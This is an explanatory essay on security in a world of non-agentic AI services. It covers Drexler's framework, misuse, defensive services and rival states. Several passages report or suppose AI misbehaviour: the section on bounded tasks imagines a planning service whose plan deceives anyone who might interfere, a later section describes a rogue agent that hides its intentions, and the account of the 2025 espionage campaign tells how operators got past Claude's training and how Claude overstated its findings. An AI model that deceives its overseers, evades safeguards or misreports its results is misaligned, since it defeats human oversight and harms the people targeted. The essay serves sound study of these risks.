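# Misuse and security in a world of powerful non-agentic AI services

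## What AI services are, and who directs them

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources and time. Examples include machine translation, speech recognition and internet search. Some researchers expect even very powerful AI to mostly take this form, or recommend that it should. The world would then have highly capable AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own, but people, companies and states could still use them to pursue theirs. How secure such a world would be is disputed.

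The fullest account of it is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler objected that most authors pictured advanced AI as a rational agent, a sort of mind with plans. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is perform tasks for clients. The definition used above comes from a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

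### The translator and the agent

Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. The system takes text in one language and produces text in another, which completes the job. Mathematically, it is a function from strings of characters to strings of characters.

A good translation system needs to know a great deal. Translating a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry, translating a novel takes an understanding of human motives, and there is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping. In a 2018 talk called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler imagined a translator that knew everything about the world and human beings. Such a system would be superintelligent-level, meaning far better than the best humans at its task, but it would still have no goal beyond translating the text it was given.

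Knowledge, learning and ambition can exist separately in software, which is hard to picture because in people they come together. Developers train a translation system in one process and run it in another, and the version they release can stay fixed however many texts it translates. Nothing carries over from one job to the next unless someone builds the system that way.

An agent is a system that pursues goals in the world over time and chooses its own steps towards them. Drexler admits there is no sharp definition. His working test in the talk is whether a system is best thought of as directed toward goals, and whether it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car passes that test, so it is an agent. It also provides a service, since it takes a passenger to an address and stops there. The two terms overlap, and whether a system's goal has an end matters more for safety than which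 term applies. The car's task is finished when it arrives, whereas a standing instruction to make as much money as possible is never complete.

### From single services to general ability

A translation tool cannot design an aircraft, but Drexler argues that a collection of narrow tools could amount to general intelligence. His model, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), has four steps.

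AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as choosing the design of a neural network or tuning its settings. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one by one. When Drexler wrote, researchers had already used machine learning to find network designs that outperformed those of human experts, although people still had to define what the search would cover. He expected that dependence on human insight to last for some time.

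Automated research produces new services. As Shah describes it, researchers take a problem, define a space of possible solutions, set an objective and let an optimisation method find a system that does well. The more of this work machines do, the faster new services appear. Some of these services are research tools, so they speed up further progress. The improvement happens across the whole field, much as it does among human researchers today, without any system rewriting itself.

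Developing AI services is itself a service. A client describes a need, and the development system interprets the request, asks about whatever is unclear, proposes designs, builds and tests one, and later monitors and upgrades it. The development system may train a new system or combine existing services.

The collection can do any task because the development service supplies a new service wherever no existing one fits. Drexler says that "comprehensive" here corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. No single service needs to handle that full range, because the collection as a whole covers it.

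### Why bounded tasks look safer

The classic fear about advanced AI is that it would seek power for its own ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals: surviving, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Drexler illustrates the point with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that even the narrow aim of playing the best possible chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

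Drexler accepts the argument but stresses that it applies only when the final goal concerns the future. A system translating a single sentence gains nothing from acquiring more resources or protecting itself from being switched off, and trying to do either would slow the translation. If developers reward quality and efficiency, they discourage such efforts, so stronger optimisation narrows the system's behaviour.

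This works well for translation, but less obviously for services that produce plans. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, imagined a request for a plan to cure cancer. He asked why a bounded planning service wouldn't produce a plan that deceives anyone who might interfere, or one that causes human extinction. Shah conceded that the power-seeking could reappear in the plan even if the planner had no such aims. He thought it would be easier to deal with there, but admitted that he could not really say why. Part of the answer may be that a person can read a plan and refuse it. But Wei Dai had in mind somebody who removes that check on purpose to build an agent quickly, so in his example the outcome depends a good deal on who is using the service.

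### Principals, adversaries, defenders and bystanders

A service's principal is the person, company or state that directs it and decides what it is used for. Drexler usually speaks of clients, but in software the client of one program is often another program. The principal is the party at the top of that chain, whose goals the programs serve.

Drexler deliberately chose a hard case as his example, a military command with superintelligent-level planning services. The commanders would ask for options that strike different balances between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and the reaction abroad, and then choose among them. They would not want a system that guesses their wishes. He expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave them time to choose and because they do not want to give up their power. Each piece of planning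 in this example is a bounded task, though the war aim behind it may not be. Drexler likewise says in the report that organisations that employ services would naturally pursue the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, even though those goals would only hinder a service.

An adversary is a principal who uses services against others. Defenders use them to find, prevent or limit attacks. Bystanders do neither but may still bear much of the damage, like patients at a hospital shut down by an attack. One party can hold several of these roles. A government, for example, may protect its own networks while breaking into a rival's. Drexler's examples of future services include computer hacking, computer security, theorem proving and military strategy.

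### Four sources of harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the ways AI can cause harm into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. These categories apply to AI services with little change.

Misuse is harm that a principal intends or knowingly accepts, done with a service that works as asked. One example, from Drexler's talk, is AI-enabled propaganda that swings an election. Nothing in the system has malfunctioned, so ordinary engineering improvements would not have helped. "Knowingly accepts" covers cases such as a company that sees that its product harms people and keeps selling it.

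An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a translation service might get the dose wrong on a medicine label, leading a patient to take ten times too much. Google DeepMind considers severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Testing and other standard safety practices can remove much of the danger of accidents because no adversary is looking for weak spots.

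Harm can also come from misalignment, in which an agent's own aims lead it to pursue something its principal did not want. Drexler mentions a money-maximising system with open-ended internet access and no checks on it, which might learn to manipulate people in ways its owner never intended.

Harm can also arise from the interaction of many actors. For example, two states might each arm themselves with AI because the other does, and the race might lead to a war that neither planned. This could happen even if every system worked and both governments had defensible reasons. Google DeepMind notes that such structural risks often need an approach tailored to each one.

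The four categories overlap. Wei Dai objected, in the same discussion, that talk of misuse leaves out how AI may by default worsen people's own failings, even when nobody means any harm. He would rather ask how to design the combination of humans and AI to minimize total risk. His objection has merit, since a government that goes to war after misjudging an AI service's advice fits more than one category. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies, as testing does little against a principal who wants the harm and monitoring for malicious users does not fix a faulty label.

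AI agents can also be misused. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that generally intelligent agents aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. The more reliably a system does what people ask, the more useful it is to someone who asks for something terrible. The paper holds that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, but that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

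### A model and a recommendation

The AI systems of 2026 include many agents, so the services world is not simply a description of the present. Developers sell programs that accept a goal, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase, and then work towards it for a long time, choosing their own steps.

A section of Drexler's report presents the AI services model as both a description of how developers were building AI and a recommendation that they continue in the same way, which he considers safer and no less productive. He also thought somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to. Shah doubted that services would remain competitive, because he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once developers could make one. The timing of such agents matters a great deal for defence.

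In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that events have favoured his view, because what people call "agentic" systems mostly organise work on set tasks and the leading products combine many components. These products support him more on the bounds of the task than on the absence of agents. A program that repairs one fault and stops has done a bounded job, but it has also planned and acted in the world, which is enough to make it an agent by the test he gave in 2018.

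In 2019, Drexler expected that services such as translation, aircraft design and hacking would, or readily could, run on substantially distinct systems. Today, one large language model can translate a letter, summarise a contract or write a program, depending on its instructions. That makes the principal more important. An owner can withhold a dangerous service if it is a separate product, but if one model provides all the services, the owner has to control what people do with it.

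There are three main positions on the security of a world with such services. Drexler states the first in his preface: what AI systems might choose to do is a fairly tractable problem, so attention should shift to what humans might choose to do with them. He also holds the second, that a world which prepares in time can use equally powerful defensive services to keep itself secure. Critics of his view hold the third, that rivals with equal services may still attack each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) lend support to the critics by warning that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely.

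## The first position: without agents, the danger lies with people

Drexler never presented this position as a formal argument, and he gives deliberate misuse a single short paragraph in a report of about 210 pages. Later authors have developed parts of the case more fully, some without sharing his interest in services.

The argument starts from three premises. A service can do good or harm depending on who directs it. An obedient service carries out its principal's aims without screening out harmful ones. The more capable the service, the more harm a single principal can do. If the services have no aims of their own, the main danger comes from human aims.

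### Neutral, obedient and capable

Drexler calls AI services neutral in their potential applications, and adds that people already use them to do intentional harm. For example, a translation service can translate a recipe or a ransom note. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) makes the same point about knowledge in *ASI existential risk*. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the benefits could not have come without the weapons, because a deep understanding of nature makes both possible. He uses ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world.

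A neutral service may still be better at some jobs than others. In *Book Review*, a review of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes a worry of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to be naturally better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. If he is right, services will be more useful to principals with measurable aims, even if nobody misuses them.

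An employee who receives a monstrous order may refuse it, warn somebody or do the job badly, whereas an obedient service just carries it out. Developers train their systems to turn down dangerous requests, and Nielsen grants that this has had some success, but he doubts that it will last. People disagree about which requests are too dangerous, and he thinks armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds knowledge from them. Safeguards are also cheap to undo. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who with colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to give far more help with a dangerous biological task. The premise that services obey therefore holds better for those who run their own systems or can get past the refusals than for an ordinary customer of a careful company.

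On capability, Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders came to want to end the world. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and it ran several weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but fell far short of what the leaders wanted. Most groups with such wishes have been much less competent, which has protected everyone else. Nielsen fears that advanced AI would supply the competence they lack. Many more people want power over others than want the world to end, so his case doesn't rest on cults.

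The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because removing one source of danger makes the others a larger share of the total even if none of them has grown.

### Drexler's list of risks

Drexler names several risks of a services world, and only one of them requires malice.

Somebody could use an AI development service to build a dangerous agent, such as one that is general, autonomous, and self-modifying. Drexler thinks such agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks if nobody directs or constrains them properly. He also thinks that good services reduce the practical reasons for building such agents and provide tools for managing them.

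AI services could give more power to people who already intend harm. Drexler expects this to happen partly in familiar ways and partly in ways nobody has yet imagined. He also expects the same services to help with detection and defence. He calls for studying new policy options but does not propose any.

Other harm comes from applications that are useful to their buyers. "One person's service may be another person's threat", he writes, and it may threaten a business, a job, someone's privacy or military security. A service that analyses satellite pictures for farmers might also reveal where an army has parked its tanks. Such conflicts are political, because both sides can have legitimate interests.

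People may also welcome services that are bad for them. Drexler's examples are games designed to be more addictive, comfortable filter bubbles, and messages optimised for appeal with no regard for truth. Alexander imagines an infinitely addictive version of Facebook. Because the people harmed are also the customers, Drexler suspects that the resulting questions about values and policy may be intractable.

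One other item on the list doesn't fit the first position. Services that interact with each other might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The danger would then come from how the services combine, and it would be hard to find a principal to blame.

### The reckless developer

Drexler expects that, without constraints on the whole system, advanced AI will let people build systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". He classes both as bad-actor risks, and says these include acts that create the classic danger of a runaway agent.

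This makes the first position partly true by definition. Suppose a developer builds an agent to make money and loses control of it, and the agent ruins a country's banks. Most writers on AI risk would call that an AI disaster. Drexler would class it with the acts of bad actors, because somebody chose to build the agent. His reason is that if services already do everything useful, nobody needs to build such an agent, and the authorities can try to stop the person before the agent exists. Once the agent is running, however, its own aims matter a great deal, and blaming the developer doesn't help contain it.

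"Bad actor" is also a poor description of some of the people who might do this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes their possible motives. A few people would be happy to see machines replace humanity. Others are under competitive pressure, don't understand how large the risk is, or want a more human-like companion and give it a drive to preserve itself. Using AI services to build such an agent is misuse if the developer knows the danger and goes ahead, but a mistake if the developer honestly misjudges it, even though the resulting agent may be the same.

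### A system without goals can still have a bad user

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals. One part comes up with theories to explain data, and another answers questions by estimating the probability of each possible answer. The system is trained to explain a fixed body of data, so it gains nothing by changing the world, and it keeps no memory between questions. The researchers intend it for scientific research and for checking the actions that AI agents propose. They also hope it will help people build more advanced AI safely.

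The design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call for further measures against misuse, because a principal could ask such a system how to build a dangerous new weapon. A principal could also make it the thinking part of an agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes, by adding a goal and persistence to the system's knowledge. They warn that this, too, could end in humans losing control.

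A services world therefore stays free of agents only as long as principals don't want to build them or somebody can stop them.

Bengio and colleagues want to combine technical guardrails, security around the system and legal controls. In a technical guardrail, a copy of Scientist AI estimates the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and it goes ahead only if that probability is below a set limit. This should work well against an outside customer. It works less well against a government that runs its own copy and can change the limit or switch the check off, or against insiders who want to seize power.

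### Nielsen's objection to the division

People have told Nielsen that he is worried about misuse rather than about AI agents that escape control. He emphatically rejects that reading. He cares about how much destructive power advanced AI provides, whether people or machines use it. In a June 2025 postscript, he grants that "misuse" is in some sense literally correct. But he denies that misuse and runaway AI are separate problems, because how people handle one strongly affects the other.

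His main example is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Christiano and others developed a technique that uses people's judgements of a system's answers to help train it. The technique made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, which helped it become hugely popular, and its success helped set off a race for more powerful systems. Nielsen concludes that alignment research reduces some risks but also brings dangerous capabilities closer. He adds that whether a system is safe always depends on its environment.

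This supports Drexler's premise about capability but doesn't depend on his model. Nielsen expects developers to build agents with their own interests, because the work is profitable and intellectually satisfying. His deepest worry, which Bostrom also raises in his "vulnerable world" hypothesis, is that some cheap technology could allow almost anyone to cause mass destruction, and that danger would remain even without such agents.

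Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best reply is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, through laws, police work and technical controls, and that they will have AI to help them. He agrees that this will work well in the short term, but fears that AI will later improve too quickly for institutions to keep up. His colleague Steve Byrnes objected instead that if a single AI system ends up dominating the world, its alignment will be what matters. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that companies will pay for anyway.

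Nielsen's claim about acceleration is hard to test because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without alignment research. ChatGPT's popularity is good evidence that well-behaved systems sell, but weaker evidence that alignment research has increased the danger overall. Nielsen says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

### Many principals, each very unlikely to attack

The first position can hold even if most people aren't dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 principals have services powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting one in any given year. The chance that none of them makes an attempt that year is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one attempt each year.

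Now suppose that defences stop 99% of attempts. Each principal's yearly chance of succeeding drops to one in a million, and the yearly chance that anyone succeeds drops to about 1%. Over fifty years, the chance that anyone succeeds is about 39%.

| Principals | Attempts that defences stop | Chance of a success in one year | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 63% | practically certain |
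| 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 10% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 1% | 39% |

If ten times as many principals have such services, the share of attacks that get through must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same. Good defences can also cost far more than an attack. Nielsen's example is fire, which one person can start at no cost. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on defence against fire in 2014 and still suffered $55 billion in losses.

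All these figures rest on three unrealistic independence assumptions: that one principal's attempt has no effect on whether another makes one, that we learn nothing about the next attack from stopping one, and that every year is like the last.

Attempts might come in clusters, for example during a war or just after a new capability becomes widely available. If the average stays at one attempt a year, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year will then be lower than 63%. But during a cluster, defenders will face many attacks at once and may no longer be able to stop 99% of them.

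Defences can also share a weakness. Suppose the 99% figure means there is a 99% chance that the defences stop every attack for fifty years and a 1% chance that they stop none. The fifty-year risk is then about 1% instead of 39%. The average number of successful attacks over the fifty years is still one half, but they all occur in the 1% case where the defences fail. A successful attack might inspire imitators, which would raise the average, while arrests and deterrence could lower it.

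### Whether the total danger falls

The calculation also helps answer whether a world without agents is safer or just dangerous in a different way, which the first position leaves open.

There are good reasons to think a world without AI agents would be safer. It would avoid the disasters that dangerous agents could cause. An agent that turned against its developers might be able to copy itself and hide its intentions, and it would not tire or grow old. Human adversaries, by contrast, usually want to survive, and others can threaten, bargain with or arrest them.

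On the other hand, people adopt systems more quickly when they trust them, so more principals would hold powerful ones. Reliable services are also more useful to an adversary, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar argument about well-aligned agents. In the example, ten times as many principals meant ten times as many attempts. The danger from people could therefore grow by more than the danger from agents shrinks, particularly if services spread faster than defences improve.

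Nobody has measured either quantity. The argument is a good reason to pay more attention to principals, but no reason to believe that the total risk is small. It also depends on nobody building dangerous agents, and Drexler expects that somebody will unless others prevent it.

### People who mean well

Wei Dai's objection to the word "misuse" affects the argument's conclusion as well as its wording. If well-meaning people can also do great damage, human aims are only part of the problem. He worries in particular about AI changing people's circumstances very quickly. Human judgement developed in familiar conditions and may fail in unfamiliar ones, as a machine-learning system can in situations unlike its training.

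Experts working with something new can cause a disaster without intending to. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths, though accounts differ on how many, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

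Shah was more optimistic, as he explained in the discussion below his summary of Drexler's report. If people acknowledge such problems, they can develop services to help with them. One service might assess how disruptive a new technology will be, and others might look for people's blind spots or check whether a plan closes off too many future choices.

Dai asked how anyone would build the service that assesses new technologies. There is little data to train it on, since each new technology creates a situation without close precedents, and a narrow system could easily miss what is new about it. A system that reasoned well about anything might be able to do the job, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies. Shah admitted that he couldn't say how to build the service and was relying on the general pattern that AI keeps becoming able to do more complex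 tasks.

He compared this progress to a tree, in which a difficult task at the top divides into simpler ones further down. Dai used the comparison to restate his worry that services protecting people might appear only near the top of the tree, or outside it, while access to the simpler services below would be hard to limit. People could then change the world quickly before they had good advice about the changes. This worry is separate from his doubt about whether defenders would have time to prepare for hostile agents, because it doesn't depend on there being an enemy.

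Shah replied that this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone disputed it. Dai had said only that the protective services may come late, and nothing in the exchange proves that they will. But Shah's optimism depends on their arriving in time, and he gave no reason to expect that they would.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a case of deliberate misuse. In September 2025 the company detected a spying operation that used its Claude models. It attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

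People set the aims, chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting systems to breaking into them, and had the final say on which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one part of an operation, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators still had to check the results, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

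Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful work, so it wasn't simply obedient. But the operators got past that training, and Claude still served their aims.

The case is weaker evidence about a world without agents. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that can act for long periods with little supervision. It was working as an agent by the definitions used here, and it saved human labour largely because it could choose and carry out its own steps. A service that only answered questions would have left much more of the work to people, and nobody can tell from this case how much it would have helped the group. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, but GTG-1002 was skilled and well funded.

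Anthropic is also the main source of evidence, and it can see only how people use its own models. It has found many more cases since. Malpedia, an online library of research on malicious software, lists 37 of the company's group labels under a later Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts and notified the affected organisations. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data.

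## The second position: defensive services can keep the world secure

In 2019, Drexler suggested that AI services could protect the whole world from attack if defenders got them early and in large quantities. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers and the investigators who caught them used the same AI model.

In his 2019 report, Drexler describes what he calls an AI-stable world, in which security services protect everyone physically, whatever hostile actors may want. He starts from the way societies keep order now, through police, local surveillance, military intelligence and arms control. These work imperfectly, and between states, weapons bought for defense can usually be used to attack too, so each side's precautions alarm the other, which arms in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Drexler therefore wants services that are impartial and "genuinely defensive".

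His argument relies on a period of unopposed preparation, in which defenders have powerful services and build protection before anyone can use comparable power against them. Critics doubt there will be such a period. If there is, he thinks defenders could take four steps.

### The four steps

The work begins with design contests in which one set of AI services, the red team, designs attacks and another, the blue team, designs protection against them. The teams compete in physical simulations that deliberately give the attackers better technology than they are likely to have in reality, while giving the defenders far more equipment. For example, the attackers might have drones faster than any that exist, and the defenders might have a hundred interceptors for each drone. The contests should produce a survey of possible attacks and the conditions under which a defence blocks them with an ample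 margin of safety.

Drexler says a thorough search would need a good approximation to what Bostrom calls technological completion, the point at which people have developed every important technology that is possible. The technologies would only have to be designed, not built, but this is still a very demanding assumption. Biasing the simulations towards attackers helps if a real attack is a weaker version of a simulated one, but not if it is of a kind that nobody thought to simulate.

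Defenders then build the winning designs before anyone needs them. This takes materials, factories and computing power, and it leaves the world with security services that have more than enough capacity. Drexler expects that a civilisation with superintelligent-level services could mobilise enormous resources for this. He links the step to Bostrom's "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The step assumes that somebody will pay for the systems, that somebody has permission to install them, and that there is enough time.

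Surveillance is meant to establish a reliable upper limit on what each untrusted actor can physically do, so that the installed systems can be prepared for it. This is easier than finding out what the actor intends. If a group's workshop can't hold more than 500 drones, defenders can prepare for 500 without knowing how many there are or what they are for. Drexler adds that the limit shouldn't be excessively cautious, since defenders who greatly overestimate what everyone can do would end up restricting harmless people. The method works best for threats that need large, visible equipment. Surveillance also creates dangers, which depend on who controls it.

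Finally, security services act on those limits, using the blue team's methods, with resources to spare, to stop threats before they develop. Crude measures might include forceful intervention or tight restrictions on what people may own. Drexler presumes that well-designed measures could be milder, chosen to be acceptable in each situation as long as the whole system still works. In the drone example, defenders might station interceptors near the workshop and leave it open. This assumes that a mild measure can work as well as a harsh one, and that the defenders have authority to act on other people's land or property.

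### Resources and superpowers

Drexler expects defence to succeed mainly because, in a range of possible conflicts, security systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages" in resources for analysis, planning, intelligence gathering and deploying equipment. A newly built agent would appear in a world that already had many services, whose combined capacity would greatly exceed its own. Developers could also use equally capable systems to monitor it.

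The advantage in resources that defenders need depends on how much more it takes to stop an attack than to mount one. A hundredfold advantage is plenty if defence takes ten times the resources of attack, but too little if it takes a thousand times as much. Drexler gives no estimate of this ratio, and only tests can provide one.

Drexler supports the point about resources by distinguishing superpowers from supercapabilities. Bostrom lists six possible superpowers of an AI agent: amplifying its own intelligence, economic production, developing technology, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. He defines an agent as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, even if many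 others share it. A chess program on a phone can beat any human champion, but it gives no advantage against an opponent with the same program.

Whether an agent with superhuman hacking skills could take over the world's computers therefore depends on who is defending them. Drexler accepts that superpowers could arise. If one developer automated its research before the others and kept the tools to itself, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all others combined. He thinks this depends on how events unfold and perhaps on people's choices.

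Equal abilities don't make people safe, though. Two neighbours with equally good rifles have no superpower over each other, but either can still shoot the other. The distinction between abilities and superpowers explains why one party might fail to take over the world. To show that nobody will do terrible damage, Drexler also needs to show that defences would work.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

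Some attacks will be too fast for a person to approve each response. Drexler notes that computers already react faster than people when launching defensive missiles, and that a side that refuses such help may lose. This could look like a first step towards AI systems running the world's defence by themselves, as leaders hand over one decision after another.

He thinks the slide stops at tactics, because leaders have the time and the motive to keep strategy for themselves, as in his example of the military command. A strategy developed slowly can still include very fast responses. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. In an emergency, a leader could pick from a list of good options by instinct.

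The nuclear example also shows the risk of approving a response in advance. Leaders make the decision before they know the circumstances, and a false alarm might trigger the response. Drexler expects that surprises requiring a new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, especially for leaders who have had superintelligent-level advice. That is plausible when one well-advised side faces a weak opponent, but less so when both sides have such advice. In his later essays, he stresses how unpredictable a war between two such sides would be.

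### Software with a proof

Drexler makes his boldest claim about computer security. He writes that practical operating systems can already provide "mathematically provable, hence unhackable, security guarantees", and refers the reader to seL4.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the computer. Its developers have a proof, which a computer has checked, that the code does what a precise mathematical specification says it should. Further proofs show that a correctly configured seL4 system stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. In a car, for example, an intruder who took over the music player couldn't use a programming error in the kernel to reach the brakes. No amount of intelligence helps an attacker find an error that isn't there, which is why the example matters so much for Drexler's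 argument.

The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the specification sets the right requirements. It doesn't show that the programs running on the kernel are free of flaws, rule out every leak of information through the timing of operations, or stop a user from giving a password to an impostor. The first proof, from 2009, covered a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, whereas a complete modern operating system has tens of millions. "Unhackable" fairly describes the properties that the developers have proved, under their assumptions, but not a whole computer.

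In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to extend such guarantees to much more software by writing programs together with their proofs. A checking program then accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. This would remove much of the labour, but people would still have to decide which properties to prove, and proving the wrong ones would not make the software secure.

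### From rogue agents to human adversaries

Drexler's 2019 proposal appears in a section titled "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability" and is mainly about misaligned agents. He also mentions hostile and untrustworthy actors, which could include people, but he sets aside "thorny" questions about human perceptions, preferences and actions. Those questions matter far more when the adversary is human.

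Parts of the reasoning apply to any adversary. A workshop holds the same number of drones whether a person or a machine runs it, and a proof about a program's security applies no matter who attacks it.

The proposal applies best to small private groups. Like a new agent, a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo starts with few resources and faces much stronger authorities, who can get a warrant, search its buildings and arrest its leaders. The defenders do have more resources here, although a group that needs little equipment may still escape notice.

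A powerful state is a much harder case. A new agent would have to acquire factories and weapons, but a state already has them, so any realistic estimate of the most it could do will be high from the start. It can keep foreign surveillance out of its territory, and rivals who tried to impose surveillance by force might start the war they wanted to prevent. A state also makes its own laws, so a government that wants to use services against its citizens can do so through the police and present this as a security measure.

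The argument from resources also changes, because the world's security services might outspend a single agent a hundred to one, but two equal states can't both outspend each other. They can both spend much more on defence than on attack. If each has 100 units of resources and puts 90 into defence and 10 into offence, each meets an attacking force of 10 with a defence of 90. This works only while both sides keep to that division and neither can turn its defensive equipment into offensive weapons.

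So the 2019 proposal can become a plan for peace between states, but only with an agreement that it didn't need against rogue agents.

### The case against one governing AI

A common alternative in writing on superintelligence is a single, very powerful AI agent that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. Drexler thinks no one can define those values in a way that people would generally accept, or build a system that they would trust to do this. He also thinks an attempt to take control, open or secret, would probably provoke powerful opponents into acting first.

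Drexler argues that physical security avoids these problems. This has some force, since people who disagree about how to live can often agree that they don't want to be attacked. But his alternative reduces the problem without removing it. People would still need to place a great deal of trust in a security service strong enough to stop every attack, and a state might see a rival's plan to install one as an attempt to take control.

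He writes that his analysis "necessarily raises more questions than it can explore". The questions are mostly political, and include how to enforce security, how to entrench a constitutional order, and how different systems of law could coexist. He also asks whether powerful actors would see their interests as close enough for them to move towards such a world at all.

### Goals that rivals can share

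Drexler had begun to work on that last question in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses the word for futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer. He thinks advanced AI could make such futures possible by expanding production, perhaps a thousandfold.

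He treats the benefit of resources as logarithmic, a standard way to express that extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot. Suppose that two rivals each hold half of the world's resources, and that every tenfold increase in a rival's holdings counts as one point of benefit. They can let the resources grow and then divide them equally, or one rival can try to seize 90% of the total. Suppose also that a rival who tries this and fails ends up with what it had at the start.

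| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from seizing 90% | Chance of success that makes the attempt worthwhile | What the other side keeps if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 points | 0.43 points | above 41% | 30% of what it had |
| Thousandfold | 3.00 points | 3.26 points | above 92% | 200 times what it had |

Greed adds about a quarter of a point in both rows. With thousandfold growth, the rival risks three points for that gain, so it would have to be almost sure of success. A real conflict might also leave it worse off than at the start, making the attempt even less attractive.

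The result depends on considering the whole expansion at once. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* specifies a single large move, not a series of small steps. If leaders think only about the next few years, and resources grow by 50% in that time, the first row of the table applies. Drexler's 2024 essay version of the talk therefore says that incentives will change only if people understand the prospects in advance, which may be a lot to ask of governments.

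States sometimes fight over things that production can't increase, such as a particular piece of land. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler concedes that his figures for material gain may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil" and the joys of crushing an adversary. Abundance also doesn't remove fear. A rival with a thousand times the resources could build a thousand times the weapons, so it may be rational to arm against it even if there is nothing left worth stealing.

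### Defence between rival states

Drexler took up the problem of fear in *AI Prospects*, a series of essays he began in 2024. He now describes rival states deploying defensive systems together and checking on each other, instead of one impartial service protecting the world.

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) objects to the common phrase "defense-dominant technologies" because the phrase suggests that defence is safe only if a defensive weapon beats an offensive one in an equal fight. The paper predicts that AI will make production so fast that states could deploy defences in overwhelming numbers. A mediocre interceptor may be good enough if there are a hundred of them for each missile. States would also have to verify that nobody was secretly building more missiles.

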